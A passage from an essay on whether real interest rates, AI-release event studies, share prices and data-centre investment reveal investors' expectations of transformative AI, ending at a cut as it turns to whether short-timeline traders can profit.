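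Economists had already studied how new products affect saving. In his talk *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Philip Trammell imagines a society whose only product is horses. Its economists might well have concluded that people gain less and less from each increase in consumption, because nobody needs a fiftieth horse and they couldn't have known about products that didn't exist yet. Scanlon (2019), in *New goods and asset prices*, added new products to a standard asset-pricing model and found that whole new groups of products make people save more, which lowers the safe interest rate. Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023) quotes a paper in which Trammell uses the same effect to explain how people can save a lot even though they quickly tire of more of the same products.

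If new products raise the value of an extra dollar by *b* each year, for someone whose spending doesn't change, the Ramsey rule becomes

*r* = ρ + θ*g* + δ − *b*

With 30% growth and θ = 1, *b* would have to be 28% a year to keep the real rate at 3%. After ten years, new products would have made an extra dollar about sixteen times as valuable as it would be to an equally rich person who could buy only today's products. Better televisions probably wouldn't have that large an effect. Extra years of healthy life more plausibly could, since a very rich person might still badly want to buy them.

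A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* gives a good reply. As people got richer, new products slowed the fall in the value of an extra dollar but didn't stop it. The commenter expects the same with AI and, more importantly, thinks most investors would too. Low rates would then still be evidence, though not proof, that investors don't expect AGI soon. The commenter agrees that longer lives could be an exception, depending on what they cost.

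The historical data support this reply. Past growth also brought new products, from antibiotics to smartphones, yet Chow and colleagues found that real rates rose by about half a percentage point for each extra point of expected growth. The objection holds only if AI brings unusually many new products for the growth it causes, or unusually good ones. It might, but that would hold down rates today only if investors expected it years in advance.

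New products could also make growth hard to recognise. Statisticians measure real growth by averaging the growth in the quantity of each product, weighted by how much people spend on it. Suppose the output of existing goods doubles in a year, but they become so cheap that people spend only 2% of their money on them. The other 98% goes on new medical treatments, whose quantity grows by 3%. Measured growth is then 0.02 × 100% + 0.98 × 3%, or about 5%. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, argues more generally that measured growth can slow down even while the economy's ability to produce things grows faster. So investors could expect transformative AI without expecting 30% growth in the official figures.

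### What low rates can still show

In 2023, Chow and colleagues concluded from low real rates that investors didn't expect a high probability of either explosive growth or extinction. Their conclusion about extinction is better supported than the one about growth. People have no use for bonds, government surpluses or new products if everyone is dead, so none of these mechanisms makes a risk of extinction lower interest rates. But rates could still be low if investors expected some risk of extinction. A one-off 10% risk in the coming year adds only 1.1 percentage points to the ten-year rate, and anxious workers might cancel out that increase by saving more.

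Whether low interest rates are evidence that investors don't expect rapid growth from AI depends on how the gains will be divided. Low rates are strong evidence that investors don't expect AI to make nearly everyone much richer within a few years, but weak evidence that they don't expect it to do most jobs by then. Someone who expects mass unemployment and enormous profits may well want to hold some bonds.

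A rough calculation shows how much weaker the evidence becomes. Suppose ordinary real rates have an 80% chance of occurring if investors don't expect transformative AI soon and, under the original theory, only a 5% chance if they do. Seeing ordinary rates then divides the odds that investors expect AI soon by 16, so someone who began at 20% should drop to about 1.5%. Now suppose there's a one-in-three chance that forces such as those in Maresca's second paper are strong enough to keep rates ordinary, making ordinary rates 80% likely even if investors expect AI soon. The 5% then becomes ⅔ × 5% + ⅓ × 80% = 30%. The odds fall by a factor of only 2.7, and the same person should drop to about 9%.

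One in three is probably too high a chance that Maresca's second paper is right, given how much borrowing by owners it has to rule out. But even a one-in-ten chance would give the person an estimate of 3.8%, about two and a half times the original answer. These are estimates of what investors believe, so anyone using them to predict when AI will arrive also has to decide how much investors know about it.

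## What have bond markets done as AI advanced?

Real interest rates are much higher than they were in 2020, but most of the rise happened before ChatGPT existed. The ten-year TIPS yield averaged 2.78% in October 2026, according to FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity*. In FRED's earlier figures, it was about zero in January 2020, fell to −1% that August, and had risen to 1.52% by November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. FRED's thirty-year yields followed a similar path.

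| Monthly average | Ten-year TIPS | Thirty-year TIPS |
|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | 0.04% | 0.43% |
| August 2020 | −1.01% | −0.35% |
| November 2022 | 1.52% | 1.60% |
| January 2023 | 1.29% | 1.42% |
| Latest | 2.78% (October 2026) | 3.28% (2 December 2026, one day) |

The yield on twenty-year TIPS averaged 2.92% in September 2026, up from 2.50% in May, according to ALFRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 20-Year Constant Maturity*. The ten-year yield rose 0.6 percentage points between June and October, while AI was solving famous mathematical problems. Bond investors were also worried about inflation and expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates, so the increase may not reflect AI progress.

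### What can the levels rule out?

Under the assumptions used earlier, a 50% chance that explosive growth starts in three years adds 5.6 percentage points to the ten-year real rate. If investors believed this today, the ten-year real rate without AI would have to be about −2.8%, far below anything in FRED's monthly figures. A 20% chance adds only 1.9 points, which would put the rate without AI at about 0.9%, close to the actual rate for much of 2018. Today's rate is therefore good evidence that investors don't share the most confident short timelines, but it doesn't rule out that they see a one-in-five chance of explosive growth starting that soon.

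The rise since January 2023 is also hard to interpret. Suppose that AI caused all of it and that investors had previously given transformative AI no chance. The earlier limit on how much such a belief can raise a rate, rearranged, gives the smallest probability they could now hold:

*p* = 1 − e^(−*h* × rise in the rate)

The ten-year yield has risen by about 1.5 percentage points, and the thirty-year yield by almost 1.9. If AI caused these increases, the calculation implies that investors see at least a 14% chance of explosive growth or extinction within ten years, and at least a 43% chance within thirty. Those beliefs are reasonable for someone with moderately long timelines. But real yields can be high for other reasons. In November 2008, during the financial crisis, ten-year TIPS yielded 2.89%, more than in October 2026, partly because they had become hard to sell.

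Christensen and Rudebusch tried to remove such distortions. They measured r* as the short-term real rate that investors expect five to ten years ahead, which they estimated with four models of bond prices that subtract the extra return for tying up money. Two of the models also adjust for how easily TIPS trade. Between the low in 2020 or 2021 and September 2025, their estimates of r* rose by 0.96 to 1.47 percentage points, depending on the model, and by 1.16 on average. A survey of professional forecasters also shows a rise of about one point. Thirty-year TIPS yields rose by almost three points over roughly the same period, so if the models are right, less than half of that rise reflects a change in the short-term real rate investors expect in the long run.

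### Yields around thirty AI releases

An event study can better isolate the effect of AI because it compares yields shortly before and after AI news. Andrews and Farboodi studied 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major new version of its main model. They chose these four companies because their models ranked most consistently near the top of a public leaderboard where people compare chatbots' answers. Seven of the dates are in 2022 and 2023, seven in 2024 and sixteen in 2025.

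The study tracked yields from 30 trading days before each AI model release to 30 trading days after, about six weeks on each side. The window starts before the release because information can leak early. METR, for example, had access to GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did. On average, Treasury yields fell around the releases, by more than 10 basis points at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks afterwards. TIPS yields fell too, so lower expected inflation can't be the whole explanation.

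Some press accounts have this the wrong way round and say that bond prices fell, when in fact they rose.

The long windows are a problem because AI companies release models so often that they overlap. Thirty windows of 61 trading days add up to 1,830 days, but the whole period has only about 800. About nine in ten trading days between the first release and the last are in at least one window. In 2025, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a Monday and OpenAI released GPT-4.5 that Thursday, so Tuesday's change in yields came one day after one release and two days before the other.

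A simple average would count Tuesday's change twice. Andrews and Farboodi instead used a regression, a statistical method that divides each day's change among the releases near it:

change in yield on a given day = *α*(days since release 1) + *α*(days since release 2) + … + everything else

Here *α*(1) is the typical change one day after a release, and *α*(−2) is the typical change two days before one. The sum of the values from *α*(−30) to *α*(30) is the total change around a typical release. The method assumes that every release has the same effect and that the effects add up. This is a strong assumption, since it treats a minor Grok update like the arrival of ChatGPT, but the windows overlap so much that some such assumption is unavoidable.

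### Could chance explain the falls?

Yields move every day for reasons unrelated to AI, so thirty arbitrary dates might also show a fall. To find out how likely that was, Andrews and Farboodi ran a *permutation test*. They drew 5,000 sets of random dates, matching the number of real releases in each year, and ran the same regression on every set. If AI releases don't affect yields, the real dates should give a result much like the random ones. The p-value measures how unusual the real result is. A p-value of 0.04 means that about 2% of the random sets gave a fall at least as large as the real one. That share is doubled because the test would also have counted an unusually large rise.

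The permutation test assumes that companies choose their release dates independently. But one company may hurry because a rival has just released something. A stricter *time-shift test* preserves any clustering of releases by keeping their dates fixed and sliding the whole history of yields backwards or forwards by up to 199 trading days. This test needs many months of data after the last release, so Andrews and Farboodi had to drop the eight releases after 7 July 2025.

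Andrews and Farboodi also separated good news about AI progress from bad news, using Metaculus forecasts of when the first general AI system will arrive. Metaculus defines this as a single system that can pass a demanding Turing test, control robots and do well on several tests of knowledge. The median forecast moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of the other 13. The p-values below account for the number of bonds they tested, since testing many at once makes it easier to find something unusual by luck.

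| Releases | Test | 15 days each side | 30 days each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Permutation | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All | Time-shift | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| AGI forecast moved earlier | Permutation | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| AGI forecast moved earlier | Time-shift | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| AGI forecast moved later | Permutation | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| AGI forecast moved later | Time-shift | 1.000 | 1.000 |

At the usual 0.05 threshold, the result for all releases is significant in only one of its four tests. The result for good-news releases is significant in three of four, and a p-value of 0.007 is fairly strong evidence for such a small sample. The evidence is weaker over the 30-day window that Andrews and Farboodi prefer. They note that most of the change seems to happen within the 15 days before a release, which would justify a shorter window. The September 2025 version of their paper already used 15 days,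 which eases the usual concern about choosing a window after seeing the results.

A significant result for one group and an insignificant one for the other doesn't prove that the groups differ. Andrews and Farboodi also ranked the releases by how far the AGI forecast moved and by how far yields moved, then tested whether the two rankings were correlated. Over 15 days they were, with a correlation of 0.61 for ten-year TIPS and a corrected p-value of 0.003 across all the bonds. Over 30 days, the correlation fell to 0.22 and the p-value rose to 0.441.

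If good news about AI lowers yields, bad news should raise them, but yields didn't rise around the 13 disappointing releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even these releases may have been mildly good news. On another Metaculus question, the probability that AI will match human intelligence before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the disappointing releases, compared with 1.3 around the others. This is weak evidence because the probability was above 95% by autumn 2023 and could hardly rise further, so nearly all of the difference comes from the earliest releases.

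### Other news in the same weeks

A twelve-week window around an AI release also contains Federal Reserve meetings, inflation figures and sometimes a crisis, all of which can also move bond yields. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed on 10 March 2023, four days before OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released the first Claude, and frightened investors bought government bonds. Yield changes after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 may also have another explanation, because Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, said that day that the Fed might slow its rate increases as soon as December.

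Andrews and Farboodi tried several ways of ruling out such coincidences:

- They dropped every possible set of one, two or three release dates. Without any single date, the results were similar. Without certain pairs or trios, yields still fell around the good-news releases but the falls were no longer statistically significant.
- They controlled for surprises in economic data, stock market volatility and the tone of economic news. The falls around good-news releases remained significant for longer bonds.
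- They replaced the random dates with the dates of Fed meetings, technology conferences, economic data releases and Treasury auctions. The falls were still unusual at long maturities.
- They analysed 2022–23, 2024 and 2025 separately. Yields fell around good-news releases in all three periods, although 2024 had only three such releases.

These checks make it unlikely that one dramatic week produced the whole result, but they can't rule out several smaller coincidences. Controls for general economic news also can't account for everything that affects bonds over three months.

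The evidence from other markets is mixed. Yields on highly rated corporate bonds fell around good-news releases, much as Treasury yields did. But the S&P 500 and Nvidia's share price mostly moved no more than around random dates, and Treasury trading volume didn't change. That's a little surprising if investors were revising their views about the economy's future, though prices can move without much trading when everyone revises in the same direction.

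### What would the falls say about investors' beliefs?

Andrews and Farboodi first interpret the falls with a simple model much like the Ramsey rule, *r* = ρ + θ*g* + δ. The real rates investors expect between ten and twenty years ahead fell by 0.098 percentage points around the average release, compared with other dates. If people are as impatient as before, either expected growth (*g*) or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (δ) must have fallen. With θ = 2, expected annual growth would have to fall by 0.049 points, or the chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Extreme outcomes are extinction and a world so rich that money no longer matters, since a bond is worthless in both.

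Neither belief is easy to accept once the effects of all 30 releases are added up. Expected annual growth would have fallen by 1.47 percentage points, which is most of the US economy's normal growth rate. The annual chance of an extreme outcome would have fallen by 2.93 percentage points. Investors would have had to start out believing that this chance was at least 2.93%, or about 45% over twenty years, and then become less and less convinced while AI kept improving.

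Andrews and Farboodi call these numbers surprisingly large and doubt the model behind them, particularly its assumption that people can insure against every risk, including losing a career to AI. If anxious workers or wealthy savers buy more bonds when AI improves, as in the theories described earlier, yields can fall even when investors expect faster growth. Safer government finances could also lower yields, although the cost of insuring against a US default showed no clear pattern around the releases.

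Bond prices also provide a test of the claim that only the chance of an extreme outcome changed. Extinction would make an ordinary Treasury and a TIPS bond of the same maturity worthless. If only its probability fell, both prices should rise by the same percentage. But ordinary Treasuries gained more than TIPS at long maturities, so something else must have changed, probably expected inflation.

The conclusion has changed since the first versions of the paper. The September 2025 version covered releases in 2023 and 2024 from five companies, including China's DeepSeek. Andrews and Farboodi read the fall in yields as a sign that investors expected slower growth, fewer extreme outcomes or both. They estimated that the yearly chance of an extreme outcome fell by 0.208 points per release, about twice their later estimate. In July 2026 they offered that reading as one of several that their data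 can't distinguish. Under some of the others, investors could be more optimistic about growth after a release.

Both versions conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously, but the evidence doesn't require that conclusion. Bond investors might just expect better AI to lower inflation a little and let the Fed cut rates sooner. TIPS yields fell most at short maturities around good-news releases, which gives this explanation some support. A belief about the 2040s would more naturally show up in long bonds.

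Still, the sign of the result is a problem for the simple theory. If an impressive release raises investors' probability of explosive growth or extinction within ten years from 10% to 11%, the ten-year rate should rise by up to 11 basis points. Andrews and Farboodi instead found a fall of about that size. If investors reasoned in line with the 2023 argument, even fairly small changes in their beliefs could have shown up in this kind of study.

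### Models that anyone can download

Nearly every model in those studies was *closed-weight*, meaning that the company sold access to it but kept secret the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone can download an *open-weight* model, change it and run it on their own computers. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) added more open-weight releases, such as Meta's Llama and models from France's Mistral and China's Alibaba, for a total of 24 closed and 23 open models.

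Yields moved in opposite directions. The ranges below cover the estimated changes in 30-year bond yields from 15 trading days before a release to 15 trading days after it.

| | Closed-weight releases | Open-weight releases | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-year Treasuries | Down 13–18 basis points | Up 11–15 | 27–30 |
| 30-year TIPS | Down 7–10 | Up 7–9 | 15–18 |

Across all 47 models, the effect was close to zero. The evidence is strongest for the fall in yields around closed releases and for the difference between open and closed releases. The rise around open releases is less certain, and in some of Björkegren's checks it's hard to distinguish from the general trend in yields.

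Open and closed models use much the same technology, so it's odd that open ones should raise yields and closed ones lower them. Björkegren suggests that open models let many more companies build their own AI systems, which might require them to borrow. The gains from open models might also reach more people, whereas the profits from a closed model go mostly to its owner. This would fit the theories in which AI lowers rates by making a few people rich and everyone else anxious. But Björkegren didn't test these explanations directly, and open and closed releases might have coincided with different economic news.

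Dividing the data in enough ways can also produce a pattern by chance. Björkegren compared releases by how good the model was, how far it lagged behind the best one, whether the AGI forecast moved earlier or later, and whether an open model came from China. None of these made a consistent difference. If five such comparisons were all noise, there would be a 23% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 and about a 5% chance of at least one below 0.01. The difference between open and closed models for 30-year Treasuries has a p-value below 0.01, and comparing the two was the purpose of the study, so luck is a possible but unlikely explanation.

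Björkegren did not find an effect of AGI forecasts, which is harder to reconcile with Andrews and Farboodi, whose best result depends on those forecasts. The effect may be missing partly because Björkegren's main comparison mixed open and closed models, whose effects could cancel out. Among closed models alone, yields seemed to fall more when the AGI forecast moved earlier, but the estimate was extremely imprecise. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek to their data, yields still fell around the good-news releases, though the evidence was weaker.

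### Shorter windows and the rise in r*

Christensen and Rudebusch think the long windows include too much unrelated news. They argue that investors with money at stake should react quickly, so they used only the day before each release, the day itself and the day after. Their 26 AI dates run from November 2022 to September 2025 and mostly match Andrews and Farboodi's. One exception is Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Andrews and Farboodi date to 30 January 2025. Christensen and Rudebusch moved it to 11 December 2024, when the model first appeared in Google's log of changes for software developers.

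To find out whether news about AI could explain the rise in r*, they added up only the changes inside the windows. They did the same for 52 pieces of news about government budgets and for the Fed's meetings. The changes in r* below are averages across the four models, measured from each model's low point to September 2025. The changes in TIPS yields start in January 2020 and are calculated from the average daily changes that Christensen and Rudebusch report.

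| Days counted | Change in r* (basis points) | Change in ten-year TIPS yield (basis points) |
|---|---|---|
| Around AI releases (75 days) | −28 | −97 |
| Around Fed meetings (138 days) | −23 | −117 |
| Around budget news (139 days) | +23 | +26 |
| All days | +116 | About +160 |

Estimates of r* fell by 23 to 35 basis points around AI releases, depending on the model used to estimate it. The average daily fall was statistically significant at the 10% level in three of the four models, but at the 5% level in only one. Christensen and Rudebusch say the falls were spread fairly evenly across the release dates. So AI releases don't seem to have raised r*, and may have lowered it slightly.

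This is useful support for Andrews and Farboodi, because three days contain much less unrelated news than twelve weeks. But both studies use almost the same releases and the same bond market, so the support isn't independent. Unrelated news can also fall within a short window. For example, the US government published inflation figures on 15 May 2024, the date both studies give for xAI's Grok 1.5. With only 75 days in the sample, a handful of such coincidences could affect the result.

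A three-day window may also be too short. Investors blamed DeepSeek's R1 model for a sharp fall in Nvidia's shares on 27 January 2025, a week after the model's release. Bets on GPT-5's release date started to move four days before OpenAI released it, and information about how much better it would be had been leaking for months. If investors learn about a model gradually, a short window misses some of the effect, and the true effect would be larger than Christensen and Rudebusch's estimate. But leaks are a less convincing explanation for why yields in Andrews and Farboodi's results start to fall two or three weeks before a release, unless many investors hear about new models much earlier than METR did.

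Yields also fell around Fed meetings, a very different kind of news, which makes the fall around AI releases look less special. Over the whole period, ten-year TIPS yields rose by about 1.6 percentage points. Ignoring a few days that belong to more than one group, they must have risen by around 3.5 points on days with no major AI release, Fed meeting or budget news. Christensen and Rudebusch call the rise in r* a puzzle. They suggest the cause may be global, such as increasing barriers to trade and investment between countries, since r* seems to have risen in many countries at once.

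They also suggest that investors may learn about AI from earnings calls, rumours and its gradual spread through the economy. Someone who has watched colleagues use AI for a year could come to expect faster growth without reacting to any particular release. If many investors changed their minds this way, they would push real rates up a little on ordinary days, and a study of release dates would miss the increase.

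## What should short timelines do to share prices and other assets?

The share prices of AI companies are a poorer gauge than bond yields of whether investors expect transformative AI, because AI can change both a company's profits and the rate at which investors discount them, often with opposite effects on the price. This may be one reason why the S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares showed no clear pattern around the model releases that Andrews and Farboodi studied.

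### Faster growth can lower share prices

A share is worth its future dividends, discounted at the return investors require. If dividends grow at a steady rate forever, then

price = *D* / (*r* − *g*)

Here *D* is next year's dividend, *g* is its growth rate and *r* is the required return, which is the safe real rate plus the equity premium. With a dividend of $4, a required return of 6% and growth of 2%, the price is $100.

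Now suppose that AI permanently raises growth, in both dividends and the economy, from 2% to 5%. Under the Ramsey rule, the safe rate rises by θ points for each extra point of growth. If the equity premium stays the same, the price depends on θ as follows:

| | *r* | *g* | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth | 6% | 2% | $100 |
| Faster growth, θ = ½ | 7.5% | 5% | $160 |
| Faster growth, θ = 1 | 9% | 5% | $100 |
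| Faster growth, θ = 2 | 12% | 5% | $57 |

When the economy doubles, so does the dividend. With θ = 1, each dollar is then worth half as much to shareholders, and the two changes cancel out. With θ = 2, each dollar is worth a quarter as much, so the doubled dividend is worth half as much as before. The formula breaks down when *g* reaches *r*, so it doesn't work for permanent 30% growth, but the reasoning about doublings also applies to a temporary growth explosion.

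Economists disagree about whether θ is above or below 1. According to Chow and colleagues, macroeconomists often assume values that make faster growth lower share prices, while specialists in asset pricing typically assume the opposite. One study of mortgage borrowers implies a θ of about 10, in which case a single extra point of growth would cut the price from $100 to $31. Yet Chow and colleagues' own bond data suggest a θ of about half, and share prices would then rise. (Their paper states the general condition the wrong way round, though its example is correct.)

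### Profits that never reach today's shareholders

In *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, an appendix to their original post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) call it "simply futile" to extract expectations about AI from share prices. Their main reason is that shares are worthless if AI kills everyone. A yearly extinction risk of 1.5% adds 1.5 points to the required return, which in the example with θ = ½ brings the price back down from $160 to $100. An investor who expected both 5% growth and this risk would therefore pay as much for the share as someone who expected neither. The safe real rate would be three points higher, however, so these expectations would show up in bond prices.

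Even if AI is safe, its makers may not keep the profits. A government might nationalise a company that built transformative AI, or tax away most of its gains. If investors see a 50% chance of that, they will pay only half as much for those profits. Companies could also give profits away. When Chow and colleagues wrote the appendix, OpenAI had capped its investors' returns, and other companies could promise something similar.

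Competition could have the same effect. Suppose AI can do work worth $1 trillion at a cost of $100 billion. A monopolist might keep most of the $900 billion gain, but several companies with similar models would undercut one another until customers got nearly all of it. Customers would be richer, but AI shares might not be worth much. Chow and colleagues give the example of someone who bought shares in carmakers around 1900. Cars transformed the economy, but most early carmakers failed.

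The profits might also go to companies whose shares investors can't buy. In 2023, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was publicly listed. Ben West, commenting on the appendix, pointed out that Microsoft's shares could still reflect OpenAI's success, because Microsoft was about to invest $10 billion in OpenAI and was rumoured to stand to receive up to $105 billion. Microsoft's market value was about ten times its annual revenue, so West reasoned that the deal might add $1 trillion, or 60%, to that value. Halperin replied that the multiple applied to annual revenue, while the $105 billion might arrive over many years. Spread over ten years, it would add only about 6%. Microsoft's shares rose by around 1% when it announced the deal, though investors had probably expected it.

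### Chip shares compared with the rest of the market

Matthew Barnett, another commenter, accepted most of these points but thought the conclusion went too far. Barnett proposed comparing the shares of semiconductor companies with the whole stock market. Most big chipmakers are listed, new competitors can't easily displace them, and they profit whichever AI company wins. In October 2023, Barnett noted that Nvidia's shares had risen by about 161% in less than a year.

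Comparing chipmakers' shares with other shares removes most of the effect of interest rates, because higher rates lower the value of nearly all shares. Unfortunately, it also removes the effect of extinction risk. The remaining difference reflects a belief that chipmakers' profits will grow faster than other companies'. That belief would be correct even if the economy grew by only 3% a year, as long as AI companies kept buying enormous numbers of chips. Chip shares are therefore a reasonable measure of expected demand for AI, but weak evidence of whether that demand will transform the economy.

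Progress in AI can also hurt companies whose work it might replace. *Divergent* (2026), by the Dutch asset manager Robeco, describes how shares in financial services firms, commercial property brokers, freight companies and data providers fell sharply early in the year. Investors had stopped worrying that AI was overhyped and begun to fear that it was too capable. An index such as the S&P 500 contains both winners and losers, so it might barely move even when investors completely change their minds about AI.

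### Land and commodities

If AI can replace workers but not land or copper, these could become bottlenecks, and Chow and colleagues say their value "could skyrocket". But this depends on how easily the economy can do without them, which is highly uncertain. AI might help mining companies find new deposits or help manufacturers switch to cheaper materials.

Higher interest rates also push down the prices of land and copper. A plot of land that will earn $4,000 in rent next year is worth $100,000 if investors require a 6% return and rents grow by 2% a year. If AI pushes the required return to 12%, rents have to grow by 8% a year to keep the price at $100,000. Copper in the ground pays no rent, so its owner has a reason to leave it there only if its price is expected to rise as fast as money would grow in other investments. When rates rise, owners have a reason to dig it up and sell it sooner,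 which lowers today's price unless expected demand rises enough to offset this.

The effect on land would also depend on its location. Land near a power station might become far more valuable, while land in an office district might lose value. Extinction would make land as worthless as shares, so land prices are ambiguous in the same way as share prices.

### AI shares as insurance

High share prices are usually a sign that investors expect large profits, but *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) shows how fear of AI might also lead people to pay a lot for AI shares. Chen is an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, and AI agents wrote most of the paper from Chen's outline.

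In the model, each year brings a small chance of an AI "singularity", which raises the economy's total consumption by 50%. A typical household's share of the total halves, so its consumption falls by 25%, and the owners of private AI companies get the rest. Chen assumes θ = 4, which makes an extra dollar about 3.2 times as valuable to the household after the singularity as before.

Listed AI companies pay 15% of all dividends at first and 32% after a singularity. Total dividends also grow, so those from AI companies rise to 3.2 times their previous level, while those from other companies rise to 1.2 times theirs. AI shares therefore pay out most when the household most needs the money, which makes them a form of insurance. The table gives share prices as multiples of annual dividends.

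| Yearly chance of a singularity | AI shares | Other shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1%, with a one-in-five chance that it causes extinction | 20.5 | 12.0 |

A 1% yearly chance of a singularity is enough to make AI shares twice as expensive as other shares, relative to their dividends. But they return less on average. With Chen's numbers and no extinction risk, AI shares return about 5.8% in a year without a singularity, compared with 9.7% for other shares. They gain about 150% in the year of a singularity, but this is so unlikely that their expected return is still only 7.3%, compared with 9.9% for other shares. People accept the lower return because AI shares insure them against a singularity, just as they buy fire insurance even though it loses money on average.

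The result depends on *incomplete markets*, meaning that people can't insure themselves against every risk. In the model, the household can buy listed AI shares, but not founders' stakes, shares in unlisted companies or shares in companies that don't exist yet. If it could buy these too, it could protect itself fully against a singularity. An extra dollar would no longer be especially valuable afterwards, and most of the gap between AI shares and other shares would disappear.

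In Maresca's second model the equity premium rises instead, because frightened workers can't buy shares. In Chen's model they can, so they bid up the price of AI shares and lower the return. However, Chen's explanation works only if rich people, who own most shares, expect AI to make them poorer. Chen points out that the Nasdaq, which contains many technology companies, has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015. That fits the model, but also the simpler explanation that technology companies' profits grew faster.

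### What technology companies' spending implies

Unlike share prices, spending on data centres reflects the beliefs of managers rather than investors. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, base the model described earlier on such spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. They estimate that the five companies will invest $1.09 trillion in 2027, which would be 3.4% of US GDP and about seven times as much as they invested in 2022.

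The method assumes that companies keep investing until one more data centre would only just pay for itself. If AI makes their equipment 2.7 times as productive, they want 2.7 times as much of it. Suppose they own $500 billion of equipment and normally replace $150 billion of it a year. To reach $1,350 billion within a year, they have to buy an extra $850 billion on top of the usual replacements, which raises their spending from $150 billion to $1 trillion. A sevenfold rise in investment can therefore imply a productivity gain of only about 2.7 times, which is Wachter and Wachter's estimate.

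That gain alone would add a total of about 5 percentage points to GDP growth by 2030. Wachter and Wachter also consider further jumps of the same size, with a 50% chance of one in each of two years. The two jumps are independent, so there is a one-in-four chance of neither and a one-in-four chance of both. If both happen, the total rises to 58 points and AI's share of the economy reaches 39%. They infer from the stock market's value that the chance of another jump after 2030 is roughly 4% a year.

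Growth in the model is so uncertain that investors demand an equity premium about three percentage points higher than before. They therefore discount the extra profits more heavily, so even quite optimistic investors might not pay much more for shares.

The estimate of 2.7 is much better evidence of what managers believe than of what AI will do. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, points out that companies might also overspend because they are racing to win the whole market. The figures up to 58 points are even weaker evidence, because Wachter and Wachter assumed the 50% chances to represent maximum uncertainty. The smallest estimate, 5 points, is the only one that follows fairly directly from the spending, and it is far below explosive growth.

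### The sell-off in autumn 2026

The Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% on 5 November 2026, leaving it about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Shares in chip companies fell further, losing a quarter of their value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026).

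Forecasters were shortening their timelines at the time, after METR's report on Anthropic. If investors in AI companies were thinking mainly about timelines, they must have disagreed strongly with the forecasters. More likely, they had other concerns. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) mentions worries about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction.

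Changes in financing costs can move share prices a lot even if nobody changes their mind about AI. In the earlier example of a $100 share, the price falls by 5.5% if the required return rises from 6% to 6.23%. Higher borrowing costs also reduce the value of companies that borrow to build data centres, and if those companies build less, chipmakers sell fewer chips.

Politics is harder to separate from timelines, because a government that blocks data centres may also delay AI. But other policies could lower AI share prices without delaying AI. Higher taxes on AI companies would reduce what shareholders receive. In Chen's model, government payments to people who lose out from AI also lower the price of AI shares, because those people then have less need to hold the shares as insurance.

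The recovery is just as hard to interpret. Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles*, reports that shares in companies that build AI infrastructure surged on 23 November because Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, returned. The Nasdaq 100 rose by 5.8%. It's hard to believe that investors' timelines changed enough to explain both this rise and the fall less than three weeks earlier.

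### Anthropic's share listing

Anthropic went public on 19 November, during this turmoil. It raised $81.3 billion, more than any previous IPO (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The offer price of $83 a share valued the company at about $1.5 trillion (Combs, *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*, 2026).

| | Share price | Approximate value of the company |
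|---|---|---|
| Offer price | $83 | $1.5 trillion |
| First trade, 19 November | $111.50 | $2.0 trillion |
| Close, 19 November | $97 | $1.8 trillion |
| Highest price on 3 December | $123.18 | $2.2 trillion |

*Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that on the day Anthropic's shares gained 17%, the main US share indexes fell to seven-month lows because investors were worried about AI. Anthropic's shares then slid while other AI shares recovered. By 2 December, Anthropic's shares had risen 34% in a week (Moadel, 2026, *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week*), and the next day they reached the high of $123.18 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise*). An investor who measured expectations about AI by Anthropic's shares would often have reached the opposite conclusion from one who used the Nasdaq.

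The price may also reflect the small number of shares available. Anthropic sold about 980 million shares, roughly 5% of the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that week that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply. OpenAI plans to list in 2027, and Moadel warns that Anthropic's share price could face downward pressure once insiders are free to sell. The listing and insider sales would both give investors more AI shares to buy without changing anyone's timeline.

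A value of $1.5 trillion is very high for Anthropic, which, according to Stan, had revenue of $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026 and lost $104 billion in nine months, much of it through a one-off charge. But it doesn't require transformative AI. If buyers want a return of 10% a year and Anthropic pays no dividends for ten years, the company has to be worth about $3.9 trillion in 2036. At 20 times annual profit, it would then need to earn around $195 billion a year, or about 0.6% of what the US economy produces today. Anthropic could earn that much with the economy growing at its usual rate.

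## Can someone with short timelines profit if markets are wrong?

Bond prices can reveal something about AI timelines only if traders correct mistakes. If most investors underrate the chance of explosive growth, somebody who notices has to be able to make money from it, because that person's trades would push real interest rates up. Chow and colleagues thought in 2023 that there would be plenty of money to make:

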